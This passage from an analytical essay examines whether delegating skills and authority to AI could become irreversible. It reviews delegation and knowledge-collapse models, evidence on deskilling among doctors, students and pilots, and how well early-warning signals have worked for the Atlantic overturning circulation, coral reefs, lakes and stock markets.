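In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, and also when others delegate. The two effects are equally strong in the main simulations (γ = δ = 0.5), so delegation grows whenever K + D is greater than H.

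The model has two stable states. In one, people have full capability and delegate nothing, which is stable as long as K is below 1. In the other, they have no capability and delegate everything, which is always stable. Which state a society ends up in depends on its initial levels of capability and delegation.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 individuals over 200 time steps, with 50 runs for each level of AI capability.

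| AI capability (K) | Average human capability at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Human capability falls most steeply at a K of about 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold.

Unreliable AI helped people in these simulations, because every failure made them practise. With K at 0.90, they ended with a capability of 0.127 if AI never failed and 0.346 if it failed a quarter of the time. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI had a similar effect, raising their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305.

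The paper correctly describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but elsewhere it wrongly says that the majority of capability was preserved. People still lost more than two thirds of full capability, and keeping them above one half required 40% compulsory practice. Practice one day in ten, the schedule suggested earlier for radiologists, raised capability only to 0.218.

People might use the time AI frees to get better at something else. When Park and colleagues added a second skill to the model, using the time this way helped only while AI was good at one skill and poor at the other.

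### Where the trap comes from

The paper says that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Its own first equation gives a much shorter time. Suppose people have lost all capability and then stop delegating completely, so that D is 0. The time they take to get from 0 to one half is:

**t = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)] ≈ 4.6/α**

With the paper's learning rate of 0.05, recovery takes about 92 steps. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000, which is 1/(αε). That figure assumes people keep learning at roughly their initial rate, but in the equation they learn faster as their skill returns. A separate analysis in the paper gives 77.8 steps, which is close to the correct solution.

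In the simulations, people who delegate fully lose half their capability in 23 steps, and relearning is about four times as slow. The delay is serious but hardly permanent. If a simulation's 200 steps represented ten years, people could regain half of a completely lost skill in less than five.

The trap therefore comes mainly from the second equation, under which people who depend on AI never cut back. Once they delegate almost everything, D is close to 1, so K + D exceeds H even if K falls to zero, and they would go on using an AI system that had become useless. Retraining would not reverse this either. If everyone's capability rose to 0.9 while they delegated 90% of tasks to an equally capable AI system, K + D would be 1.8 and delegation would keep growing.

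*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with another model of skill and reliance. If the level of delegation is fixed, people always end up with the same level of skill. Two lasting outcomes are possible only when people adjust how much they delegate in response to short-term results. So an employer that can hold delegation at a chosen level may avoid the trap.

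The 0.85 threshold also depends on where the simulations start. People begin with an average capability of 0.8 and delegate 10% of tasks, so delegation grows from the first step whenever K is above 0.7. In another case, described in the supplement, they begin at 0.95 and delegate 2%, and their capability stays near 1 for every K below 1. The simulations also use a setting that appears in neither equation, the range of tasks AI can do.

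A K of 0.85 is a poor trigger level because one disputed exam result would decide whether society had crossed it. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by expert human scores, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. They note that a dispute over its bar exam result would lower the estimate to 0.83.

### What school test scores can show

The paper's main empirical evidence comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted their first equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption to represent delegation. The three-parameter model accounted for about 95% of the variation in the 102 scores.

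These scores provide very little evidence about AI, because the last tests took place before pupils widely used AI chatbots. Internet use is also only a rough proxy for delegation, since a pupil may go online to practise mathematics or to avoid it.

More importantly, the researchers supplied the level of delegation from outside the model and did not test the second equation, which produces the trap. A good fit therefore cannot show that a threshold exists. The 95% figure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because countries differ from each other much more than most of them changed over the period. A model that started each country near its own first score would fit well under many assumptions about forgetting.

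The timing suggests other causes as well. The average score in OECD countries fell from 500 to 472, and 17 of those 28 points came between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. The paper acknowledges that its analysis does not establish a cause.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues describe a trap that could persist even if people stopped using AI. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People learn the two together. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare fault fixes the program, and other programmers may learn from the explanation.

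A programmer's main reward is a working program. If an AI system can fix a fault, the programmer has less reason to investigate it, and others lose the explanation. Each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own decisions, so nobody has a private reason to make up for the loss.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The model measures the stock of it, X, by how precisely people can estimate the current state of the world:

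**next period's stock = 1/[Σ² + 1/(X + Q)]**

X is the stock of general knowledge, Q is the knowledge that everyone's effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes in each period. Suppose X is 4, Q is 1 and Σ² is 0.05. Next period's stock is then 1/(0.05 + 1/(4 + 1)), which is 4 again. If AI leads people to halve their effort, Q falls to 0.5 and next period's stock falls to 3.7. If effort fell no further, the stock would eventually settle at about 2.9. But general knowledge makes learning about a particular case more worthwhile, so people make even less effort as the stock shrinks.

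Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The critical elasticity of effort is 4, at which people cut their effort by 4% when the reward for it falls by 1%. When the stock, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X². The effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is 6 and the stock halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter but actual effort falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking. If the elasticity is 2, actual effort falls only to half, which is enough for the stock to recover.

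If the elasticity is below 4, the stock therefore returns to a single positive level, although more accurate AI lowers that level. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives professions with mandatory training as an example of where learning is likely to respond less to incentives.

Above 4, knowledge can have two stable levels, a high one and zero, with a threshold between them. As AI advice becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the threshold rises until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, the high level no longer exists, and knowledge falls to zero from any starting level.

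Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy in this situation may be a temporary ban on AI advice, followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy. The ban gives people a reason to rebuild the stock of knowledge, but it works only if the stock is still above the threshold that would apply without AI. Below that threshold, knowledge would continue to disappear even under a complete ban, so a government that could only restrict AI would be past the point of no return. Better ways of sharing what people learn might still make recovery possible, because they would lower the threshold.

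If synthetic data, which AI systems generate, added new general knowledge, it would keep the stock of general knowledge from collapsing to zero. The stock could still settle at a low level, and more accurate AI advice would still reduce it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to work best where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal mathematical proofs. Even if synthetic data preserved knowledge, people might still lose influence if few of them understood enough of it to challenge an AI system's advice.

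The model is entirely theoretical and does not estimate the elasticity for any real group. Its bleakest result also assumes that AI contributes little to general knowledge. The model gives a good reason to monitor whether people still publish what they learn, but it does not yet show how close any profession is to collapse.

### What happens to doctors who use AI

The evidence from medical practice on lost skill is mixed. In a Polish study of colonoscopy, 19 experienced doctors became worse at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after their clinics introduced AI. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

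*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI assistance. The researchers compared 795 from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

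A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
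| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The differences between the periods before and after AI could be due to chance, but the two studies may not contradict each other. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty in the Norwegian result allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI also did not help these doctors find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last period.

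AI might even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better independent work, but they studied only six doctors.

### Students, puzzles and pilots

How people use AI seems to matter as much as whether they use it. *The enrichment paradox* cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which students practised mathematics over four 90-minute sessions. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than a control group on an exam without AI. Other students used a tutor version that gave hints but not answers. Park and colleagues say this version eliminated the harm, while Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, say it only reduced it.

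Park and colleagues treat the tutor group as evidence that people can recover if they keep practising. But they also say the hints prevented a loss, so this group had nothing to recover from.

Liu and colleagues ran their own randomised trials with adults. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% in the control group. But the researchers excluded people who did badly in the first part, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

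A second trial, with 585 people in the final analysis, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with people who had used the AI solving 71% of the problems and the control group solving 77%. Most of the harm was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap.

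Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget fractions. The control group had practised more, and some people in the AI group may have lost the patience to work through a problem. These trials are better evidence that AI can stop people learning than that it destroys what they already know. This matters most for beginners, because if they don't learn, their profession could lack the experts it would need to take work back from AI.

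*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked a simulated AI assistant for more help with logic puzzles when help was cheaper. Those who asked for help did worse after the researchers removed the assistant. This supports the idea that cheap AI encourages reliance, although the study covered only a short task.

Pilots offer evidence from whole careers. *The enrichment paradox* cites simulator studies in which 38% to 44% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness (knowing where the aircraft is and what it is doing), although their hand-flying skills had held up well. Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill, which assumes that nearly all the pilots could once have passed. The US aviation regulator recommends more manual flying, so the industry already has some experience of deliberate practice.

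None of these studies found a point of no return. Most measured people soon after they used AI and did not follow them long enough to see whether they regained the skill.

### When people took work back

In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. It resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The Navy could recover the skill because books, instruments and people who could teach it still existed. Ships also kept using satellites, so the Navy regained a backup without having to do all its navigation by hand.

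Paris took its water supply back from private companies in 2010. The companies' contracts had ended, the pipes were still there, and experienced workers could move to the public operator. This example is encouraging, but people had always done the work. If AI systems had run the network for 25 years, the city might have found few experienced people to hire.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting people for customer service again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs through AI had reduced quality. It did so within a few years, in an occupation with many experienced workers and fairly short training, and it kept using AI for much of the work.

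These cases show only that delegation is sometimes reversible. Failed attempts to take work back may attract less attention than successful ones. In each case, whoever wanted the work back also had the authority and money to arrange it.

### Which delegation looks reversible

Delegation looks easiest to reverse when people can be trained quickly, many people elsewhere still do the work, and the company can end its contract with the AI provider. Customer service and routine translation probably meet these conditions today. A company that regretted automating them could recover within a year or two.

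Specialist medical skills are harder to recover. If every hospital in the earlier X-ray example had delegated the work, training the first new specialists might take many years, and there might be few people left to teach them. Hospitals could still recover the skill in principle, but perhaps not before patients came to harm.

It is less certain whether shared knowledge has a point of no return. Books and recordings preserve much of it, but based on Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people may not keep it up to date if they have little personal reason to learn. Mandatory training and well-used public forums should make a collapse of this knowledge less likely.

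Delegating political or military authority looks hardest to reverse. People who want it back may need the consent of those who gained from the change, and may no longer have the means to force it. Neither model includes this loss of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that delegation is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI system and institutions that can change the arrangement.

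Different institutions may therefore reach their own points of no return at different times. We can find out whether one institution is getting closer to its own without locating them all. A tax office, for example, could switch off its AI system for a week each year. If staff completed less work each time, the office would know that taking the work back was becoming harder, and it could start training people while it still had someone to teach them.

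## What monitoring of climate tipping points has shown

Climate scientists have to look for warnings of tipping points in the records they have. They cannot experiment on an ocean current the way a tax office can switch off its AI system for a week to see how its staff manage. Climate scientists have looked for such warnings for longer than anyone has studied gradual disempowerment, and with better data, so their results give a rough idea of how well statistical warnings can work outside a laboratory or a small lake.

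Much of this work concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Salt helps the water sink by making it denser. If the circulation weakens, it brings less salt north, so less water sinks and the circulation weakens further. Rain and melting ice can start this feedback by making the surface water fresher. A collapse would make northern Europe much colder.

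### Measurements and substitutes

Researchers have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, using instruments moored across the Atlantic, satellites and electrical currents in undersea cables. For earlier years they rely on a "fingerprint", another measurement that should change with the circulation. The usual one is the sea surface temperature south of Greenland, recorded since 1870. A weaker circulation should bring less heat there. Because global warming also heats the sea, researchers subtract the average warming of the world's oceans, or some multiple of it.

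Indirect measures of the Atlantic overturning circulation show different trends. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, reports that sea levels suggest a decline in recent decades, while water density at the ocean's edges and heat exchange between the ocean and the air show no significant trend. Longer temperature records suggest that the circulation has weakened since industrialisation, but *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes this. Researchers therefore still disagree about whether the circulation has weakened, which should be easier to determine than whether it is about to collapse.

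### From a warning to a date

In *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Boers (2021) looked for critical slowing down in eight fingerprints of the circulation, four based on temperature and four on salinity. Boers also estimated the recovery rate with a method that corrects for changes in the random disturbances. Over about a century, the rate fell from near 1 to near 0, where the circulation would tip. Boers concluded that the circulation could be close to collapse.

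In the same paper, Boers repeated the analysis on historical simulations from 15 climate models, and the results are a reason for caution. The circulation itself showed a significant loss of stability in six models and the temperature fingerprint did in three, but no model showed both. Boers suspects that the models make the circulation too stable. Another possible explanation is that the fingerprint is a poor guide to the circulation's stability.

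In the preprint of *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated that the circulation would collapse in about 2057, with a 95% confidence interval from 2034 to 2128, if emissions continued as usual. They assumed that the circulation was stable until some date and then moved towards a fold bifurcation at a steady pace. They also assumed that the temperature fingerprint follows the circulation closely enough to reveal this movement.

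Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's calculations show how little time a warning based on rising variance might leave. An analyst needs decades of data to distinguish a real rise from chance, and they used 50-year windows. In their example, which uses values estimated from the temperature record, the approach to the threshold takes 110 years. The rise becomes detectable in a window centred about 47 years before the threshold. That window ends 25 years after its centre, so the analyst could not detect the rise until about 22 years before the threshold. That is less than the minimum of 30 years that Lenton and colleagues gave for reaching net zero emissions.

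According to ICCI's *Continued High Emissions Increase Risk of AMOC Collapse Between 2025-2095* (2023), the published version of the paper estimated that the AMOC would collapse between 2025 and 2095, with a central estimate of 2050. The earliest date had moved by nine years from the preprint and the latest by 33, although both versions used temperatures from 1870 to 2020. In an interview with The Conversation, the researchers complained that people had misread the interval by treating a collapse as equally likely throughout it. They later used the data archive *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024) to report two coding errors in the file that produced the estimate, and the journal published an *Author Correction* (2025).

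### Why the date is so uncertain

In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues raised a more serious problem than coding errors, which are fairly easy to fix. They repeated this kind of calculation with other fingerprints, datasets and ways of filling gaps in the old records, and the estimated dates ran from 2050 to 8065. They concluded that the uncertainties were too large to predict when the circulation would tip. Boers, who had reported warning signs in 2021, was a co-author.

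Ships took few temperature measurements in the 19th century and many more later. This increase in coverage can change the variance and autocorrelation of the data even if the ocean does not change.

The date also depends on how the circulation loses its stability. In Lohmann (2026), *Predicting tipping points*, some simple models of the circulation tip at a Hopf bifurcation, where oscillations around the stable state stop dying out and start to grow. As conditions change, the recovery rate falls in a straight line near a Hopf bifurcation, while near a fold the square of the rate falls in a straight line. Suppose the rate has fallen from 1 to 0.5 over 50 years and conditions keep changing steadily. The expected time left before tipping is then about 17 years for a fold and 50 years for a Hopf bifurcation.

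It is also unclear how much of the circulation would collapse. Water sinks in several parts of the North Atlantic, and it might stop sinking in one of them while the rest of the circulation continued. In the simple model in Lohmann's 2025 paper, which has two sinking regions, sinking can stop in one region first or in both together. The warning signals differ according to which temperature, salinity or flow an analyst tracks, so it is hard to tell from them whether a partial or a full collapse is coming, or when.

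Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen did not rule out a partial collapse of the Atlantic current, according to Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*. Andrew Watson of the University of Exeter suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper warning of a collapse* that the signs of instability might mean only a change in where the water sinks. In simulations, Greenland's ice sheet also has stable states in which only its northern or southern part survives. A warning of change is less useful to a government that cannot tell whether to prepare for a local loss or a general one.

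### Tests on simulated collapses

Lohmann calls predicting human-caused climate tipping a "zero-shot" problem because researchers have no earlier cases to test their methods on. But they can simulate collapses and see whether a method would have warned of them.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning*, used a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) with random disturbances. When the added freshwater rose over 10,000 years, the circulation collapsed at an average of 0.43 sverdrups (million cubic metres a second). When it rose to 0.39 sverdrups over 200 years, the circulation collapsed in 21% of simulations. All of these simulations received the same freshwater, so no single freshwater level separated those that collapsed from those that did not.

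The researchers then compared 50,000 simulations that collapsed with 50,000 that did not, all with freshwater rising to 0.42 sverdrups over 800 years. Variance and autocorrelation did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart 200 or 150 years before the collapse. That is a demanding test, and a warning 20 years ahead could still be useful. A neural network did better. About 100 years before the collapse, it assigned a clearly higher probability of collapse to the simulations that would collapse.

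But the network was trained on many thousands of collapses in the same model, and nobody has such a collection for the real ocean. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that these networks remain prone to false alarms, especially in cases unlike their training data.

Standard signals can also give false alarms when conditions change quickly. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) compared fast-changing simulations that tipped with others that did not. In one of the test systems, variance and autocorrelation rose in both groups. The paper's proposed indicator, which measures how badly a simplified description of the system fits its recent behaviour, separated the groups better.

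In a more detailed climate model, the Community Earth System Model, researchers slowly added freshwater to the Atlantic, and the circulation collapsed in model year 1758. This collapse has become a standard test. *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) examined what an observer would have known at each point without later data.

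| Signal | Lead time before the simulated collapse | Performance before the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | No warning | Fell below zero in the final decades |
| Variance | No lasting warning | Rose above its trigger level only briefly |
| Freshwater transport | 29 years | 45 earlier warnings withdrawn |
| Long-term memory in the circulation | 77 years | No lasting false alarms |

In the simulation, autocorrelation should have risen towards 1 as the tipping point approached, but it never exceeded 0.48. Freshwater transport, the amount of freshwater the Atlantic circulation (AMOC) carries across the ocean's southern boundary, did give a warning. However, an observer tracking it would have had to announce a turning point and retract the announcement 45 times over 13 centuries, and officials would probably have stopped listening long before the last announcement. *New Physics-Based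 Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023) uses this signal to argue that the real circulation is heading for a tipping point.

The 77-year warning looks much better, but Herrera-Marín chose the rule behind it after seeing how the signal behaved before the collapse. To test the rule fairly, he committed to it publicly and then applied it to a later part of the simulation, in which the circulation recovered. The rule failed because three alarms ended before the recovery and a fourth began after it. The longest alarm lasted 630 years and stopped 12 years too soon. It would have been a success if the recovery were dated earlier, but Herrera-Marín worked this out afterwards, so he still counted the test as a failure.

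In a further test on nine other simulations, the method gave 8 to 35 years' warning of all four collapses that occurred as greenhouse gases rose, although two of those simulations shared the early period in which the alarm came. It gave no false alarm in the two simulations with constant conditions that did not collapse, or in one further control, but it missed all three collapses caused by random fluctuations. Herrera-Marín concluded that the method can indicate whether a tipping point is near but cannot reliably predict when it will come.

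*Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin, 2026) bases its warning on the distance to a boundary instead of on slow recovery. The boundary moves over time and lies between conditions from which the circulation will collapse and conditions from which it will survive. In a simple model under rapid change, this method compared favourably with fixed thresholds. But it needs the system's equations and, like other forecasts under rapid change, the future path of outside conditions. For the climate, that path depends on how much people emit, so the method may be more useful for comparing emissions policies than for predicting when the circulation will collapse.

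### Coral bleaching and repeated events

Coral bleaching is a much clearer warning. When the water is too warm for too long, corals expel the algae that feed them and turn white. They can recover if the heat passes soon enough, but otherwise many die.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) uses satellites to track how much heat coral reefs accumulate. For each of the last 12 weeks in which the water was at least 1°C warmer than the long-term average for the hottest month, it adds the number of degrees above that average. Four weeks at 2°C above the average make 8 degree-weeks. Significant bleaching becomes likely at about 4 degree-weeks, and widespread coral death at about 8. NOAA also forecasts heat stress up to four months ahead.

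Researchers can check these forecasts within weeks by diving on the reefs or surveying them from the air. They have had many chances to do so, since the Great Barrier Reef had mass bleaching in 1998, 2002, 2016, 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024. After the 2016 heatwave, Terry Hughes and colleagues found that corals there had begun to die at only 3 to 4 degree-weeks. By comparing the heat record with coral deaths, researchers could see that the usual level for widespread death had been too high for some reefs. By contrast, a wrong trigger level for the Atlantic circulation might go unnoticed until the circulation collapses.

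| Case | Direct record | Known physics | Events available for testing | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral bleaching | Decades of satellite data | Heat is the main cause | Many | Weeks to months ahead |
| Simulated Atlantic collapse | Complete, over thousands of years | Every equation known | A few | No reliable date |
| Real Atlantic circulation | Since 2004 | Partly known | None observed | No reliable date |

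Researchers had a complete record of the simulated Atlantic and knew every equation behind it, yet the best rule for predicting when it would tip still failed its blind test. A long record and well-understood physics therefore do not guarantee a usable date for a tipping point when there are few past events to learn from.

Coral forecasts are also limited because they predict when a reef will bleach, not when it will lose the ability to recover. A reef may survive one hot summer but not three in ten years. Repeated bleaching gives researchers evidence about this lasting loss, but they cannot use it to predict the year in which a particular reef will no longer be able to recover.

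### Monitoring programmes and policy

The array of instruments that has measured the circulation since 2004 crosses the Atlantic at about 26° north. Another has operated since 2014 between Canada, Greenland and Scotland, closer to where the water sinks. These arrays will make future warnings easier to judge, but even the older one will not provide a 50-year window of direct measurements until 2054.

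Choosing better measurement sites might help. Smolders, Van Westen and Dijkstra (2025), in *Optimal Observation Locations for Early Warning*, used a simulated collapse of the circulation to look for the best sites, and noted that the real circulation's distance from a tipping point is unknown. Lohmann cautions that in such simulations variability falls in many places while it rises in others, and that the best sites might differ in another model.

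Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £81 million over five years to forecasting tipping points, focusing on Greenland's ice sheet and the ocean currents south of it. The programme funds new sensors and models, but it is too early to judge its forecasts. The *Global Tipping Points* reports, led by the University of Exeter, review evidence on many systems. The second report, published in October 2025, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already crossing their tipping point, which has a central estimate of 1.2°C of global warming.

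Warnings have changed how people manage reefs. When the sea off Florida became dangerously hot in 2023, conservation teams moved thousands of corals from underwater nurseries to tanks on land. They had a clear measurement, a response they could complete in days and the authority to carry it out.

The clearest political response to a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation has come from Iceland, whose government declared it a national security risk in 2025 and began planning for it. Iceland acted on a growing body of research, including climate models, and not on one statistical warning alone. There is no clear case of a government cutting emissions faster because an indicator of the circulation's stability had reached a certain level, and no government has agreed on such a level in advance.

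If governments did respond, the signal might become harder to interpret. Du Plessis and colleagues cite research in which warning signals failed when several influences pushed a system in opposite directions. A policy could therefore improve an indicator while leaving the system easier to tip with a single large shock. Officials would need other evidence that the danger had passed before relaxing the policy.

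## Can critical slowing down be detected in delegation to AI?

Lakes and stock markets may be a better guide than ocean currents to whether critical slowing down could give a warning about delegation to AI. Climate scientists know at least the basic physics of an ocean current, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how people come to delegate work to AI. Researchers also have only rough models of how lakes and stock markets behave, though they have long records of both.

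### Lakes under routine monitoring

Most lakes, unlike those in the experiments described earlier, have only routine monitoring records, and the data on an economy are unlikely to be any better.

Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, examined five lakes that had undergone sudden, lasting changes for well-understood reasons. They tested four indicators, including autocorrelation and standard deviation (the square root of variance), on 16 records of variables such as algae and water clarity. At least one indicator moved as expected in 14 of the 16 records, but chance could explain this, since four coin tosses produce at least one head 15 times out of 16. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in only five records. When Gsell and colleagues compared all 64 trends with artificial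 series that had no transition ahead, only three stood out in more than half of the comparisons.

A useful warning signal must also avoid false alarms. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) therefore included stable periods in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. Their plankton records from nine lakes yielded 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. They counted a change as a critical transition only if it was abrupt, followed a small change in conditions such as temperature or nutrients, left two distinct states and showed signs of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 lake-level records met that standard. Some of the others also changed abruptly, but apparently in ways that need not be preceded by critical slowing down.

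The best method, which combined several series from the same lake, classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the uncertainty ranges around both figures included 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The standard moving-window method, applied to single yearly series, was correct only 29% of the time. A neural network correctly identified 92% of the monthly series that led to a transition but only 20% of those that did not. When its training data were scaled differently, it correctly identified only 12% of the series that led to a transition and 77% of those that did not.

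These results probably overstate how well the methods work, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the data processing that helped each method most on the lakes that did change. They also found that the algae in a lake could go through a critical transition while the animals that ate them changed differently, or the reverse. An analyst watching AI would face the same difficulty if employment, skill and political influence changed in different ways.

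### Stock market crashes

Stock markets have much better records than lakes, with a price for every trading day over many decades. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examined three American and two European share indices before major crashes. Variance tended to rise beforehand, but autocorrelation did not. By the formulas given earlier, that combination points to stronger disturbances rather than slower recovery. The paper reproduced the pattern in a simple model by increasing only the strength of the disturbances.

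Rising variance might still be a useful warning, whatever causes it. In 115 years of data on the Dow Jones index, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods in which variance rose strongly. They matched nine to a crash or a smaller crisis and counted seven as false alarms. But two of the nine signals began more than three years before the crash. An investor who sold shares when one of them appeared in June 1926 would have missed most of the boom that ended in 1929.

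Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, found even less. They applied three indicators to six series from four crises, using first 200 and then 500 days of data. Two of the 36 tests were positive at the usual 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. One positive result was a rise in autocorrelation before the crash of October 1987, but the probability of such a strong trend arising by chance was 4.5% with 200 days of data and 84% with 500. They traced the other to a change in how the data were distributed, unrelated to recovery.

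One explanation that Diks and colleagues offer also applies to delegation. Traders react to forecasts, so a warning of a crash might cause one. Managers and voters who heard that people were losing control of their work might resist, as Jedlička expects, or hurry to automate before a ban. Either reaction would change the series used to make the forecast.

### The bias of studying only collapses

In 1968, the California Supreme Court overturned a conviction that rested on a mathematician's calculation. He had put the chance that a random person would match the description of the culprit at less than one in 12 million. The mistake was to treat this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. A large population may contain several people who match, and most of them will be innocent.

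*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) explains how studying only systems that collapsed can bias tests of warning signals for tipping points. The paper's simulations modelled a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Conditions stayed constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 of the simulated populations still collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. To collapse by chance, a population has to shrink several times in quick succession, which makes neighbouring values more alike and spreads the values out. A researcher who looked only at the collapsed populations would conclude that the warning signals had worked.

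The studies of Neolithic and Pueblo societies carry this risk. The bias should also have helped the signals in the five lakes that Gsell and colleagues chose, so the signals' poor results there are stronger evidence against them. Any later study of sectors where people lost control to AI will also need to include sectors where people kept it.

False alarms can be common even without this bias. In a simulated example in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a variance signal set to detect 90% of approaching transitions had a false alarm rate of 49%. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show warning signals but have no critical transitions.

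### Slow systems and mixed measurements

Warning signals are harder to detect in a system that responds slowly, even with a lot of data. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) simulated a harvested resource, such as a fish stock, as harvesting rose past a tipping point. They ran the simulation 100 times at each of several response speeds and analysed the last 2,500 values before each transition. The table gives the share of runs with a significant rise in each signal.

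| Speed of response (fastest = 1) | Autocorrelation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 80% |
| 0.8 and 1 | 89% to 94% | 93% to 96% |

Faster outside change also made the signals harder to detect. When harvesting rose slowly, autocorrelation and standard deviation both rose in every run. When it rose eight times as fast, autocorrelation rose in 60% of runs and standard deviation in 68%. This is partly because faster change leaves fewer observations before the transition, but detection was still harder when van der Bolt and colleagues kept the number of observations the same.

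They do see one advantage in slowness. A system that responds slowly may still be close to its old state after passing the threshold, so people might have time to reverse the change. If skills fade over many years, for example, an employer could pass the threshold and still have enough skilled staff to take the work back from AI.

Measuring the wrong combination of variables can also hide a warning. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) studies systems with many parts, where only one combination of those parts is approaching a tipping point. An observer who does not know which combination matters will probably measure a mix of growing fluctuations and ones that are not growing.

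Suppose an index of human skill covers many occupations, and only one is close to tipping. That occupation initially contributes 1 to the index's variance and the others contribute 9, for a total of 10. If an analyst needs a 50% rise in the total to be confident of a change, the variance from that occupation must grow from 1 to 6, by which point its recovery rate has fallen to a sixth of its initial value. Near a fold, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the distance to the tipping point, so only 1/36 of the initial distance remains. An analyst who measured that occupation alone would have seen a 50% rise with 44% of the distance remaining.

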